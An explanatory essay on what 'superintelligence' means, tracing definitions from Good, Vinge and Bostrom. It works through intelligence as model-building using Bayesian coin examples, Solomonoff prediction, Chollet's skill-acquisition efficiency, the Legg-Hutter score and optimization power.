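# What "superintelligence" means: intelligence as building accurate models, and whether the word implies general competence

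## What do the words mean, and where did "superintelligence" come from?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms humans in practically every kind of thinking. Most writers picture a computer system, though the usual definitions do not require one. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the word its standard meaning in the late 1990s, and it is now used well outside philosophy. The start-up Safe Superintelligence (2024) and Meta Superintelligence Labs (2025) use it in their names, and in October 2025 hundreds of public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

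The meaning of "superintelligence" depends partly on what "intelligence" means. Dictionaries and psychologists variously define intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, learn from experience or adapt to one's surroundings. Some people define it as the ability to build accurate models of the world and correct them quickly as evidence arrives, which they see as a simpler ability underlying the others.

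### A newcomer at the bus stop

Suppose someone moves to a new city and has to catch the 8:10 bus to work. On the first morning they trust the timetable. Over the first five working days the bus comes 4, 6, 5, 12 and 3 minutes late.

The timetable was the newcomer's first *model*, meaning an internal representation that yields predictions about some part of the world. It was a poor one, off by six minutes on average. That average is one measure of its *error rate*, which is how often, or by how much, a model's predictions or a system's steps are wrong. Measured by how often it was wrong, the timetable's error rate was 100%, since the bus was late every day.

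*Updating* is changing a model in response to new evidence. The simplest change is to expect the bus six minutes late, which would have cut that week's average error to 2.4 minutes. A more attentive newcomer remembers that it rained on the day of the twelve-minute delay, and now expects 4.5 minutes on dry days and twelve on wet ones. This rule would have cut the same week's average error to 0.8 minutes. That figure makes the rule look more accurate than it is, because the newcomer fitted it to those same mornings and has seen rain only once. A better test is how well the rule predicts next week's delays.

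*Competence* is how well a person or system performs a task now, regardless of how they became able to do it. Suppose a neighbour who has taken the bus for twenty years, the newcomer after a month of paying attention, and a visitor with a good phone app all reach the office on time equally often. They are then equally competent at catching the bus, although the neighbour took years to become so and the visitor has learned almost nothing about the buses.

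All this takes place in one *domain*, a bounded field of tasks. *Generality* is the breadth of domains in which a system performs well or can learn to. People have a great deal of it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* describes an ordinary person who can talk about almost anything, often in more than one language, and who also plays various games, serves on a jury and plans for a retirement decades away. The phone app has almost no generality. If it forecasts delays better than every dispatcher in the city, it is *superhuman*, meaning better than the best humans at a stated task, by any margin, but it is still a *narrow system*, one that performs well in one domain or a few.

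### From "ultraintelligent machine" to "superintelligence"

The idea is older than the word's present meaning. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes a timeline of early arguments about AI. It lists Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and a first version, from 1959, of an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good.

Good later supplied the definition that his successors kept quoting. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". (Catalogues disagree about the year. Good finished the text in May 1964, according to the author's note that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, and the volume that printed it has a 1965 copyright, which is the date most later writers give.)

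The word "all" in Good's definition requires breadth. Good knew that machines could be far ahead of people in one respect and behind in another. In a line from organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he gives machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination. So a 1960s computer was not ultraintelligent, despite its enormous lead in arithmetic. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.

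Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design a better machine than any person could. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

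This argument doesn't require a machine as general as the one Good defined. A machine that surpassed every engineer at designing machines, but was hopeless at everything else, could set off the same chain. Such a machine may not be possible, since designing machines superbly may also require knowing a good deal about physics, economics and the habits of the people who will use them. Good didn't need to settle this question, because his definition covered every activity from the start.

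Good was a Bayesian, a statistician who starts from a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. This is the mathematical form of updating, and few people of his day had thought harder about it. Gizmodo recounts that he did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, since no evidence could ever change a disbelief of 100 percent. Oddly, his definition of the ultraintelligent machine mentions neither models nor updating, only the machine's competence, meaning what it can do.

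The next landmark is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, in which Vinge (1993) used a vaguer phrase, predicting that within thirty years people would have the means to create "superhuman intelligence". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, was interested in the consequences. He called the event a singularity, a point at which existing models of the future stop working. He listed four ways it could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

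Vinge says much less about breadth than Good does. He attaches no list of fields to his phrase, and he uses the word "superintelligence" only in passing. He quotes Good's definition and credits Good with capturing the essence of the runaway, so he probably had something equally broad in mind, though he doesn't say so.

His explanation of why the event would matter comes close to the model-building view of intelligence. He wrote that animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests solutions in the world itself. Human beings can "internalize the world" and try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that entities running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. But he doubted that speed alone would be enough, and asked whether a dog's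 mind, run very fast, would ever arrive at a human insight.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made the requirement of breadth explicit by defining a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, three fields in which computers of the time had achieved nothing. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, which he posted to a mailing list in August of that year, wrote "greatly outperforms" instead of "much smarter" but also used "practically every field".

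Bostrom left the rest open. A superintelligence could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but he did not count them as superintelligences. One reason is that they are not intellects. The other is the breadth clause, since there are many fields in which they do much worse than a single brain. The scientific community knows more physics than any physicist, for instance, but nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it.

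The definition in general use today comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The notes of an online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which worked through the book that autumn, quote it from page 22 as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This drops the three sample fields in the 1998 definition and changes "practically every field" to "virtually all domains of interest". Both qualifications loosen the requirement a little, because "virtually" permits an unspecified number of exceptions and "of interest" doesn't specify whose interest counts. A machine that fell short only in judging perfume would presumably still qualify, but it would be hard to count one that could not deal with people, given how prominent social skills were in the 1998 definition.

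Even so, the definition requires breadth, and people who explain AI risk to the public read it that way. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* picks out "virtually all domains" as the important part and contrasts it with the narrow superiority that programs already have in chess. Writers who mean performance far beyond the best humans in only one domain can say *domain-specific superintelligence* and keep *superintelligence* for Bostrom's meaning.

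### A question about a word and a question about the world

For Good and for Bostrom, then, a system that does only one thing is not a superintelligence, however well it does it. This follows from how they use the word. Similarly, a long jumper is not a decathlete, no matter how far they jump, because a decathlete by definition competes in ten events. Whether good long jumpers also tend to be fast sprinters is an empirical question, which one can answer by timing some of them over a hundred metres.

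The corresponding question about AI is whether superhuman ability in one domain tends to bring ability in others. Suppose the bus app improved until it predicted nearly every delay. One person might expect that it must have learned a good deal about weather, road works and football crowds, and so would be useful for planning ambulance routes as well. Another might expect it to be only a very good curve fitted to several million arrival times. These two people can agree on what "superintelligence" means and still disagree about the app. They could settle the disagreement by testing the app on ambulance routes.

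The definition of "superintelligence" doesn't settle whether a program that becomes very good at one thing will also become good at others. If a laboratory announces that it is building a superintelligence, the finished system would by definition be good at strategy, persuasion and chemistry. But a program that has become superb at chemistry may still be far from good at strategy and persuasion. Similarly, a chess program is too narrow to be called a superintelligence, but its narrowness is very little evidence about what the next program will pick up along with its main skill.

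Experience with people is a poor guide to the factual question. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes report Bostrom's observation that tasks people find intellectually demanding, such as board games, had turned out to be easy for AI, while tasks that seem effortless, such as identifying objects, had been hard. Machines have since become good at identifying objects, but for decades computers played strong chess while recognizing objects less well than a toddler, a combination that hardly occurs among sighted people.

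AI researchers have long worked on both task-specific and general systems. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes "technical AI", which has limited abilities to learn or reason but excels at automating particular tasks, from "general AI", which aims to create a generally intelligent agent.

### Four systems

Four kinds of system give the two questions something to bite on.

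An *expert system* is a program that uses hand-written rules to reproduce specialists' judgments. Programmers have built them since the 1960s. The program takes the facts of a case, finds the if-then rules whose conditions match them, and applies one rule after another until it reaches a conclusion, such as a diagnosis. Bostrom described a much larger related system, CYC, an encyclopedia-like store of facts and rules of thumb that a team had been filling by hand for over a decade. He allowed that such systems might be good for certain practical tasks but did not think they would persuade a sceptic that superintelligence was coming.

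A chess engine searches possible moves and replies from the current position, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best outcome it can find against strong replies. Vinge wrote in 1993 that chess programs played better than almost all humans, and the best engines now beat everyone.

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, using patterns it learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values that training adjusts automatically, rather than on rules that people write. As Müller points out, the programmers of such a system do not really know which patterns in the data it has used, whereas anyone can open an expert system and read why it reached its verdict.

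A general-purpose language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, is also a neural network. It learns from enormous quantities of text to estimate the probability of the next word (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*). It writes by applying those probabilities repeatedly, usually after further training to make its answers useful. The text covers law, cookery, chess openings and protein chemistry, so a system that predicts all of it well has to get something right about each subject, even though predicting the next word sounds like a narrow task.

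## What does it mean to define intelligence as building accurate models?

People who define intelligence as model-building apply the point about predicting text to the world in general. A bacterium, a newcomer at a bus stop and a physicist all receive observations, and each does better with an internal model that predicts what comes next.

One version of the definition judges a system's intelligence by the models it already has. O'Reilly's *In search of a model for modeling intelligence* attributes this version to the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. On this account, intelligence derives from a model of the world in which the system operates, and a richer model that predicts more accurately makes the system more intelligent. The best models are "runnable", meaning that the system can simulate the consequences of an action without taking it. Even a single-celled organism that follows a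 chemical gradient towards food is acting on a tiny model of its surroundings. People also model one another, since so much depends on how others will react.

Another version, stated explicitly in 2023, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its observations into predictive models that generalize, meaning they also work on cases the system has not met. The two versions disagree about the newcomer at the bus stop and the neighbour of twenty years. After the newcomer's first month, their models are equally good, so they are equally intelligent if only the model counts. The newcomer is well ahead if efficiency counts, having needed only about twenty mornings of evidence where the neighbour had thousands.

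Both versions define intelligence by what happens inside the system. O'Reilly contrasts this with measures that count only behaviour, such as the Turing test or the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average success over all computable environments. O'Reilly leaves open whether a rich model is strictly necessary for intelligence, very helpful, or one route among several, but leans towards the stronger claims.

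### An equation for learning

The 2023 definition comes with a proposed equation. A system learns at a rate proportional to how much it still has to learn, and the constant of proportionality, *g*, is its intelligence. If *L* is the information that the system could learn but has not yet captured, then after time *t*

L(t) = L(0) × e^(−gt)

Suppose there are 100 bits to learn. A system with a *g* of 0.1 per hour has 37 bits left after ten hours, and a system with a *g* of 0.2 has 14. Hot coffee cools the same way, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches room temperature. Human learning curves and the training curves of neural networks often have roughly this shape, but some networks memorize their training examples, do badly on new ones for a long time, and only then begin to generalize.

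The equation needs some repairs before anyone can use it. It relies on *entropy*, the standard measure of how uncertain an outcome is:

H = Σ P(x) × log(1/P(x))

For each possible outcome, one multiplies its probability by the logarithm of one over that probability, and then adds up the results. The 2023 version leaves out the logarithm. Every term then equals one, and the sum merely counts the possible outcomes. It comes to two for a fair coin and also to two for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, which is far easier to predict. With natural logarithms, which give the answer in units called nats, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.611. (One bit is 0.693 nats.)

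The 2023 version also makes a more serious mistake in defining *L*. It takes the total uncertainty of the observations and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the model is known. This difference is the mutual information between model and observations, which is largest when the model is perfect, so the equation implies that a system learns fastest when it has nothing left to learn. The equation makes sense if *L* is instead the remaining uncertainty minus whatever is due to pure chance. Chance has to be subtracted because even someone with a perfect model of a coin, who knows that it lands heads 70% of the time, can't predict the next toss with certainty.

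Even after these fixes, *g* is hard to interpret as a property of the learner alone, because some things are harder to learn than others.

### What one toss is worth

Suppose that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and that a learner is considering only two hypotheses, that it has exactly this bias and that it is fair. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if biased ÷ probability if fair)

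Heads has a probability of 0.7 if the coin is biased and 0.5 if it is fair, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of bias by 1.4. Each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Seven heads and three tails therefore raise even odds to about 2.3:1, which is rather weak evidence from ten tosses.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. A head adds 0.336 nats of evidence for bias and a tail subtracts 0.511. Since heads come up 70% of the time, the average toss adds 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511, or 0.082 nats. Going from even odds to 100:1 requires 4.6 nats, the natural logarithm of 100, or about 56 tosses. Luck matters a good deal, though. The expected number of heads in 56 tosses is 39, but with 36 the odds are only about 7:1, and with 42 they are over 1,000:1.

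Scoring forecasts by *log loss*, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, gives the same 0.082. Someone who always gives heads a 70% chance has a log loss of 0.357 when the coin lands heads and 1.204 when it lands tails, which averages 0.611 if the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who always gives heads a 50% chance has a log loss of 0.693. The difference is 0.082 because the evidence for a hypothesis is how much lower its log loss is than its rival's.

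A third forecaster, who always gives heads a 90% chance, has an average log loss of 0.765, which is worse than that of the person who admits to knowing nothing. Yet the 70% and 90% forecasters would both call heads every time and be right on 70% of tosses, so their models would score equally if we counted only correct calls. Log loss also measures how accurate their probabilities are, which makes it a better error rate for a definition based on the accuracy of models.

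The 0.082 nats depend on the coin and the rival hypothesis, not on who is learning. If the coin landed heads 51% of the time, an average toss would supply only 0.0002 nats, and a perfect learner would need about 23,000 tosses to reach 100:1. In a real case from astronomy, Copernicus's theory did not at first fit the data any better than Ptolemy's, in which everything circles the Earth (Vastola, 2025, *What is intelligence?*). Astronomers who were slow to change their minds may have been updating quite well on observations that hardly favoured either side.

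A learner can become confident sooner by overreacting. If it gives each toss twice its proper weight, it will report odds of 100:1 after about 28 tosses, when the evidence supports only 10:1. If it started at even odds, about one in eleven of these reports will be wrong, rather than the roughly one in a hundred that odds of 100:1 imply. So "correcting quickly", in the short form of the definition, has to mean correcting as quickly as the evidence allows.

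### A slow learner and a sceptic

Two learners with different flaws can need the same number of tosses to reach 100:1 odds that the 70% coin is biased. The slow learner starts at even odds but gives each toss half its proper weight, so it gains 0.041 nats per toss and needs about 112 tosses. The sceptic updates perfectly but starts at odds of 1:100 that the coin is biased. It needs 9.2 nats, 4.6 to reach even odds and 4.6 more to reach 100:1, so it also needs about 112 tosses.

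An examiner who records only when each learner becomes sure will conclude that the two are equally good, although one uses evidence badly and the other had an unfavourable starting point. This measure can also make a learner look better than it is. If someone tells the slow learner in advance that the coin is probably biased, so that it starts at 10:1 in favour of bias, it reaches 100:1 after about 56 tosses, the same number a perfect updater needs when it starts with no opinion.

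Performance at a single point therefore cannot separate a learner's ability to learn from its starting beliefs. An examiner can separate them by giving both learners a new coin and the same starting odds, or by raising the target. To reach 10,000:1, the sceptic needs about 168 tosses and the slow learner about 224, because the sceptic needs a fixed amount of extra evidence to make up for its bad starting point, whereas the slow learner loses half the evidence from every toss.

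To address this problem, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency". ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests based on his work, uses the same definition. This efficiency depends on four things. The *scope* is the range of tasks in question. *Priors* are what the system has before it starts, such as the sceptic's odds or rules that a programmer wrote in. *Experience* is the evidence it gets to practise on. *Generalization difficulty* is how far the test departs from what the priors and practice already cover. A system scores well if it reaches high skill on tasks that differ a lot from its practice, with few priors and little experience.

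ARC Prize explains this by saying that developers with unlimited priors or unlimited training data can give a system as much skill as they like, which hides how well it generalizes. The phone app in the bus example may be such a system. Its makers could have supplied millions of past arrival times, and a user could not tell from its forecasts alone whether it had used them well.

Chollet's remedy was a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. He designed the puzzles to require only knowledge close to what people are born with, so that people and machines would start from roughly the same place, as the examiner's two learners did when given the same odds. Equal starting points are much harder to arrange with real systems, because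 nobody can directly measure the prior odds of a person or a neural network, and a developer can change a system's priors by training it on thousands of puzzles similar to those in the test.

The definition may also be too narrow. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The doubt seems justified. A mathematician who spends a year proving a theorem with methods she learned as a student has acquired few new skills, but most people would still call the proof a product of great intelligence.

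### Where the starting odds come from

The coin example had only two hypotheses, and their starting odds were arbitrary. A learner in the real world has endless hypotheses to consider, and its starting odds matter a great deal when evidence is scarce but less as evidence accumulates.

Suppose a coin lands heads three times in a row, and it is either fair or two-headed. Three heads are certain with a two-headed coin and have a probability of one in eight with a fair one. *Maximum likelihood* estimation picks the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, so it chooses the two-headed coin. *Maximum a posteriori* estimation also accounts for the prior, which is how probable each hypothesis was before the flips. It multiplies likelihood by prior and picks the hypothesis with the highest product. If one coin in a thousand has two heads, the product is 0.001 for the two-headed coin and about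 0.125 for the fair one, so this method chooses the fair coin. After ten heads in a row, the two products would be about equal. The 2023 version of the model-building definition recommends maximum a posteriori estimation but calls it maximum likelihood.

When nobody knows how rare each hypothesis is, one can favour simple ones. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a way to do this, which is to choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. Suppose that nine of ten points on a graph lie exactly on a parabola. A sufficiently wiggly curve can pass through all ten, but it takes ten numbers to specify and probably predicts nothing. A straight line takes two numbers, but it misses eight of the points, which take eight more. The parabola takes three numbers, plus two for the stray point, so its total of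 five is the shortest. The newcomer's rule about rainy days can be tested in the same way. It is longer than "six minutes late", and one wet morning hardly justifies the extra length.

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, developed an extreme version of this idea in 1964. His ideal predictor treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about a sequence of zeros and ones. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a ten-bit program gets 1/1,024. It drops every program whose output doesn't match the sequence so far, then predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote of the remaining programs.

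Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this predictor learns well enough to keep its expected total error finite, even over an infinite sequence. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probability that the predictor gives to the next symbol and the true probability. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) states that the expected total of these errors is at most (ln 2 / 2) × *K*, give or take a constant, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that generates the sequence. That process may involve chance, as a coin flip does.

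The bound follows from the same arithmetic as the sceptic's case. The predictor's hypotheses include the true process, with a starting weight of about 2^(−*K*), so the evidence has to overcome a handicap of *K* × ln 2 nats, as the sceptic had to overcome 4.6. The handicap is also the most by which the predictor's total log loss, over all time, can exceed that of someone who knew the true process from the start. For a yes-or-no outcome, the expected extra log loss of a forecast is at least twice its squared error. (With the 70% coin and a forecast of 50%, the extra loss is 0.082 and twice the squared error is 0.080.) Dividing the handicap by two therefore gives the bound. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the bound without dividing by two, because it adds up the squared errors for both possible symbols and so counts each error twice.

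If the shortest program is 100 bits long, the squared errors add up to at most about 35. An error of 0.2, such as giving the 70% coin a 50% chance of heads, adds 0.04 to that total, so the predictor can expect to make at most about 870 errors of that size, however long it keeps predicting. If the sequence involves no chance, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) limits the number of wrong guesses to about 1.4 times the length in bits of a program that generates the sequence. A predictor that starts with no knowledge of the subject therefore makes at most about 1,400 wrong guesses in learning any pattern that a 1,000-bit program produces.

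No computer can run this predictor. Taking the vote requires knowing which programs will eventually print something that matches the observations. Some programs run for a very long time before printing anything and others never print at all, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever finish. The quantity *K* is uncomputable for a similar reason.

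A better design would not solve this problem. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018), which first appeared in 2006, gives a short proof that every predictor a computer can run fails completely on some sequence that a computer can generate. For any such predictor, one can write a program that runs it and prints the opposite of each prediction. The predictor is then wrong at every step, even with unlimited time and memory. Making it guess at random doesn't help much, since the program can always print whichever symbol the predictor gives a lower probability.

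Shane Legg also proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. This counts against the idea that a short algorithm could learn everything with no built-in knowledge. But the proof concerns the worst case, in which a sequence always does the opposite of what the predictor predicts. The weather doesn't respond to forecasts that way, and a very simple predictor can learn any repeating pattern, however long and complicated the repeated part is. How much built-in knowledge a learner needs depends on which patterns the world contains.

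Another weakness of the ideal predictor as a yardstick is that a program's length depends on the programming language. A pattern that takes one short command in one language may take a page in another. The usual reply is that predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulates. The usual reply to uncomputability is to use a computable approximation. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge. Someone who uses an approximation therefore can't count on more data to remove the effect of an arbitrary choice of language.

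### Fewer examples or less time

Solomonoff's predictor needs very little data but infinite computation, so "efficient" can mean at least two things. *Data efficiency* is how little data a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. *Learning time* is how long it takes to reach that accuracy, however much data it uses. Both differ from final accuracy, the level at which a learner stops improving.

Consider two imaginary programs that learn to forecast bus delays from records of past arrivals:

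| | Careful program | Hasty program |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals needed to get within one minute on average | 200 | 20,000 |
| Computing time per arrival | 3 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| Total computing time | 10 hours | 33 minutes |
| Average error once it stops improving | 0.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |

The careful program is a hundred times more data-efficient. But a city with an archive of old records should choose the hasty program, because it will be ready about eighteen times sooner and end up more accurate.

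A city that has just opened its first bus line has no archive of arrivals, so both programs must wait for buses to come. If a hundred arrive each day, the careful program has the evidence it needs after two days and the hasty one after two hundred. The careful program, which was slower when there was an archive, now learns faster because the scarce resource is evidence instead of computation. In the equation with *g*, *t* could stand for hours or for observations, and the same learner can have a high *g* on one reading and a low *g* on the other.

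The claim that one system builds models more efficiently than another is incomplete without naming the resource it uses less of. Chollet's definition is mainly about data. A company that has already bought a large archive will usually care about time and final accuracy. When a doctor faces a new disease, how much data is needed matters a great deal to patients, because each extra case is another sick person.

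### Acting, modelling and improving the model

To explain why a system would learn instead of simply having the right answers, Vastola imagines a book that lists the best response to every possible situation. The book could not fit into the observable universe, and much of what it needed to contain would be unknown when it was printed. Real systems have limited memory, so they store rules instead of answers. For example, there are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, but people can do them all by memorizing the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Rules save memory, but applying them takes time and can introduce mistakes. Because no one knows in advance which rules will be needed, a system can save still more memory by storing a way to produce rules, which is what Vastola means by learning.

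An account of cognition from a discussion on the forum LessWrong makes similar distinctions, using three levels to locate intelligence. At the lowest level, a system looks up its response to each observation in a table. At the middle level, it uses a model to compute what to do from its observations, memories and preferences. At the top level, a process creates and improves models, mainly by reducing their prediction errors.

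Someone who leaves home at 8:05 every day out of habit is acting from the table. Someone who looks at the rain and works out when the bus will really come is using a model. If the bus company changes the route and the forecasts start to fail, someone who notices and works out a new rule is improving the model. In this account, only the top level counts as "intelligence", and the middle one is "understanding". Psychologists make a similar distinction between *fluid* intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and *crystallized* intelligence, the knowledge and skills already acquired.

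Intelligence in this sense may therefore not show in a system's everyday performance. A commuter who has a good model but can't improve it arrives on time as often as anyone while the route stays the same. An observer has to change the circumstances to find out what else the commuter can do. A static test of competence, however difficult, mostly measures the table and the model.

The account has difficulty with new problems that can be solved without a new model. A commenter on the original discussion gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who wants fruit from a thorny tree he can't climb, so he breaks a long branch off another tree and knocks the fruit down. Many people would call this a clear example of intelligence, yet he may not have changed his model of the world. He already knew that branches are long and that fruit falls when struck, and he merely combined the two. The account's author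 accepts that this can happen entirely at the middle level.

A person whose model is flexible enough to solve new problems is often a good model-builder, but a programmer or a long period of evolution could have supplied another system with such a model ready-made. The hunter-gatherer example is better evidence that the everyday word "intelligence" covers two abilities, improving one's models and getting a lot out of the models one has. The model-building definition covers only the first, which makes it clearer than the everyday word but leaves out a good deal of what people admire when they call someone clever.

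### A superintelligence on its first day at work

If intelligence is the ability to build models, then a superintelligence might be a system that learns far better than any human but has not yet learned much. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described something like this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

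The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever's New Playbook for AGI* describes the system Sutskever has in mind as a "superintelligent fifteen year old" who can learn any job extremely fast. According to Marketing AI Institute, he wants a model that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, another proposal, also measures a system by how fast it learns. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, describes artificial general intelligence by the work a system can do.

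This view is hard to reconcile with the definitions of Good and Bostrom, which concern what a machine can do. On its first morning in a hospital, the fast learner would be worse at nursing than any of the nurses there. Whether it was already a superintelligence would depend on whether "cognitive performance" includes learning, which Bostrom's one-sentence definition does not specify.

A system that can learn everything might soon know everything. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of job and the system needs a week to learn each. A single copy would take about nineteen years to learn them all. A thousand copies, each learning a different job, would take a week, if they could pool what they had learned without degrading it. Human apprentices cannot do this, and whether AI systems could do it well is an engineering question that the definition leaves open.

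Computing power would not remove every delay, either, because some jobs produce evidence slowly. A forester finds out only after decades whether a planting scheme was good, and even a system that updated perfectly on evidence would have to wait for the trees to grow, unless it could learn enough from older forests. Sutskever expects his company's system to keep learning after its release, so its first users would see it before it was good at their work.

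## Are accurate models enough, or must intelligence also act?

If Sutskever's fast learner formed accurate beliefs about every patient in a hospital but never treated one, it would be no use there, but it would still be intelligent if intelligence is only the building of accurate models. Under a rival family of definitions, intelligence is how well a system achieves its goals, regardless of what goes on inside it, so an accurate model of a patient matters only if it leads to better treatment.

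The two families of definitions often pick out the same systems, since people who understand a thing well are usually better at dealing with it. The choice between them matters because some systems understand a thing well but deal with it badly, and others do the reverse.

### A score for success

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter boiled some seventy existing definitions down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* recounts. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this phrase into a formula:

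Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far, and μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in Solomonoff's predictor. The sum runs over every environment a computer program can simulate, and the result, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the Legg-Hutter score.

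This example uses three tiny environments, each with a left and a right button. In the first, the left button always gives a reward. In the second, the right button always does, and in the third, the rewarded button alternates. One agent always presses left. The other, a learner, uses a few presses to find the pattern and then follows it. The program lengths and rewards below are invented.

| | Left pays | Right pays | Sides alternate | Score |
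|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 3 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | |
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/32 | |
| Reward of the always-left agent | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.141 |
| Reward of the learner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.250 |

The learner's score is 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/32 × 0.8, or 0.25. It scores slightly lower than its rival where left is rewarded and much higher where right is rewarded. The formula has no term for models or learning, but it rewards learning indirectly, because an agent can't know in advance which environment it is in.

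Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider it rational to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and they want agents that do so to score well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

A worse problem is that program length depends on the programming language, here called the *reference machine*. Solomonoff's predictor has the same problem. Suppose another language has a one-bit command for "left pays", while "right pays" takes six bits and "sides alternate" takes seven. The always-left agent now scores 0.504 and the learner 0.470, so their ranking has reversed even though neither agent has changed.

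More evidence can make up for a predictor's unlucky choice of language, but it can't correct the score, because the score's weights are fixed. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that, for any agent a computer can run, one can choose a reference machine that brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. The chosen machine gives most of the weight to environments that permanently stop giving rewards as soon as an agent does anything the favoured agent would not do.

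The weights can't be avoided by ranking one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment. No agent meets that standard across all computable environments, because if two agents ever behave differently in the same situation, some program rewards only what the apparently stupider one does there.

This leaves a family of scores, one for each reference machine. Researchers can still choose a simple reference machine, state their choice and compare agents on it, without proving that it is the only fair one. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the score is computable only in the limit, and propose an approximation for practical tests. According to *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel would change the measure itself, by concentrating on the kind of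 environment that people have to deal with and giving agents credit for using few resources. His version is no longer universal, but readers can inspect a list of realistic environments and object to it.

### Optimization, prediction and steering

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a different measure of success called *optimization power*. To calculate it, one ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, then finds the fraction that rank at least as high as the one it achieved. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit of optimization power.

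Suppose someone wants ten books in alphabetical order. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible arrangements is fully alphabetical, so achieving it takes about 21.8 bits of optimization. Achieving an arrangement in the best thousandth takes about 10 bits.

The number of bits depends on which outcomes we count as different. If each book can also stand upside down, and the owner cares which way up it is, there are 1,024 times as many arrangements and the same tidy shelf represents 31.8 bits. This resembles the problem with the reference machine, but it is usually easier to agree on a sensible list of outcomes.

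The bits also don't measure how the books got into order. A person who knows the alphabet can sort them in a minute. Someone who shuffles them at random until they are in order will need about 3.6 million shuffles on average, which at twenty seconds each is more than two years of continuous work. Both people get 21.8 bits. Yudkowsky therefore distinguished intelligence from optimization power by dividing the power by the resources used and requiring it across many domains. This brings his definition closer to the model-building one, because the sorter saves time by being able to tell where a book belongs without trying every position.

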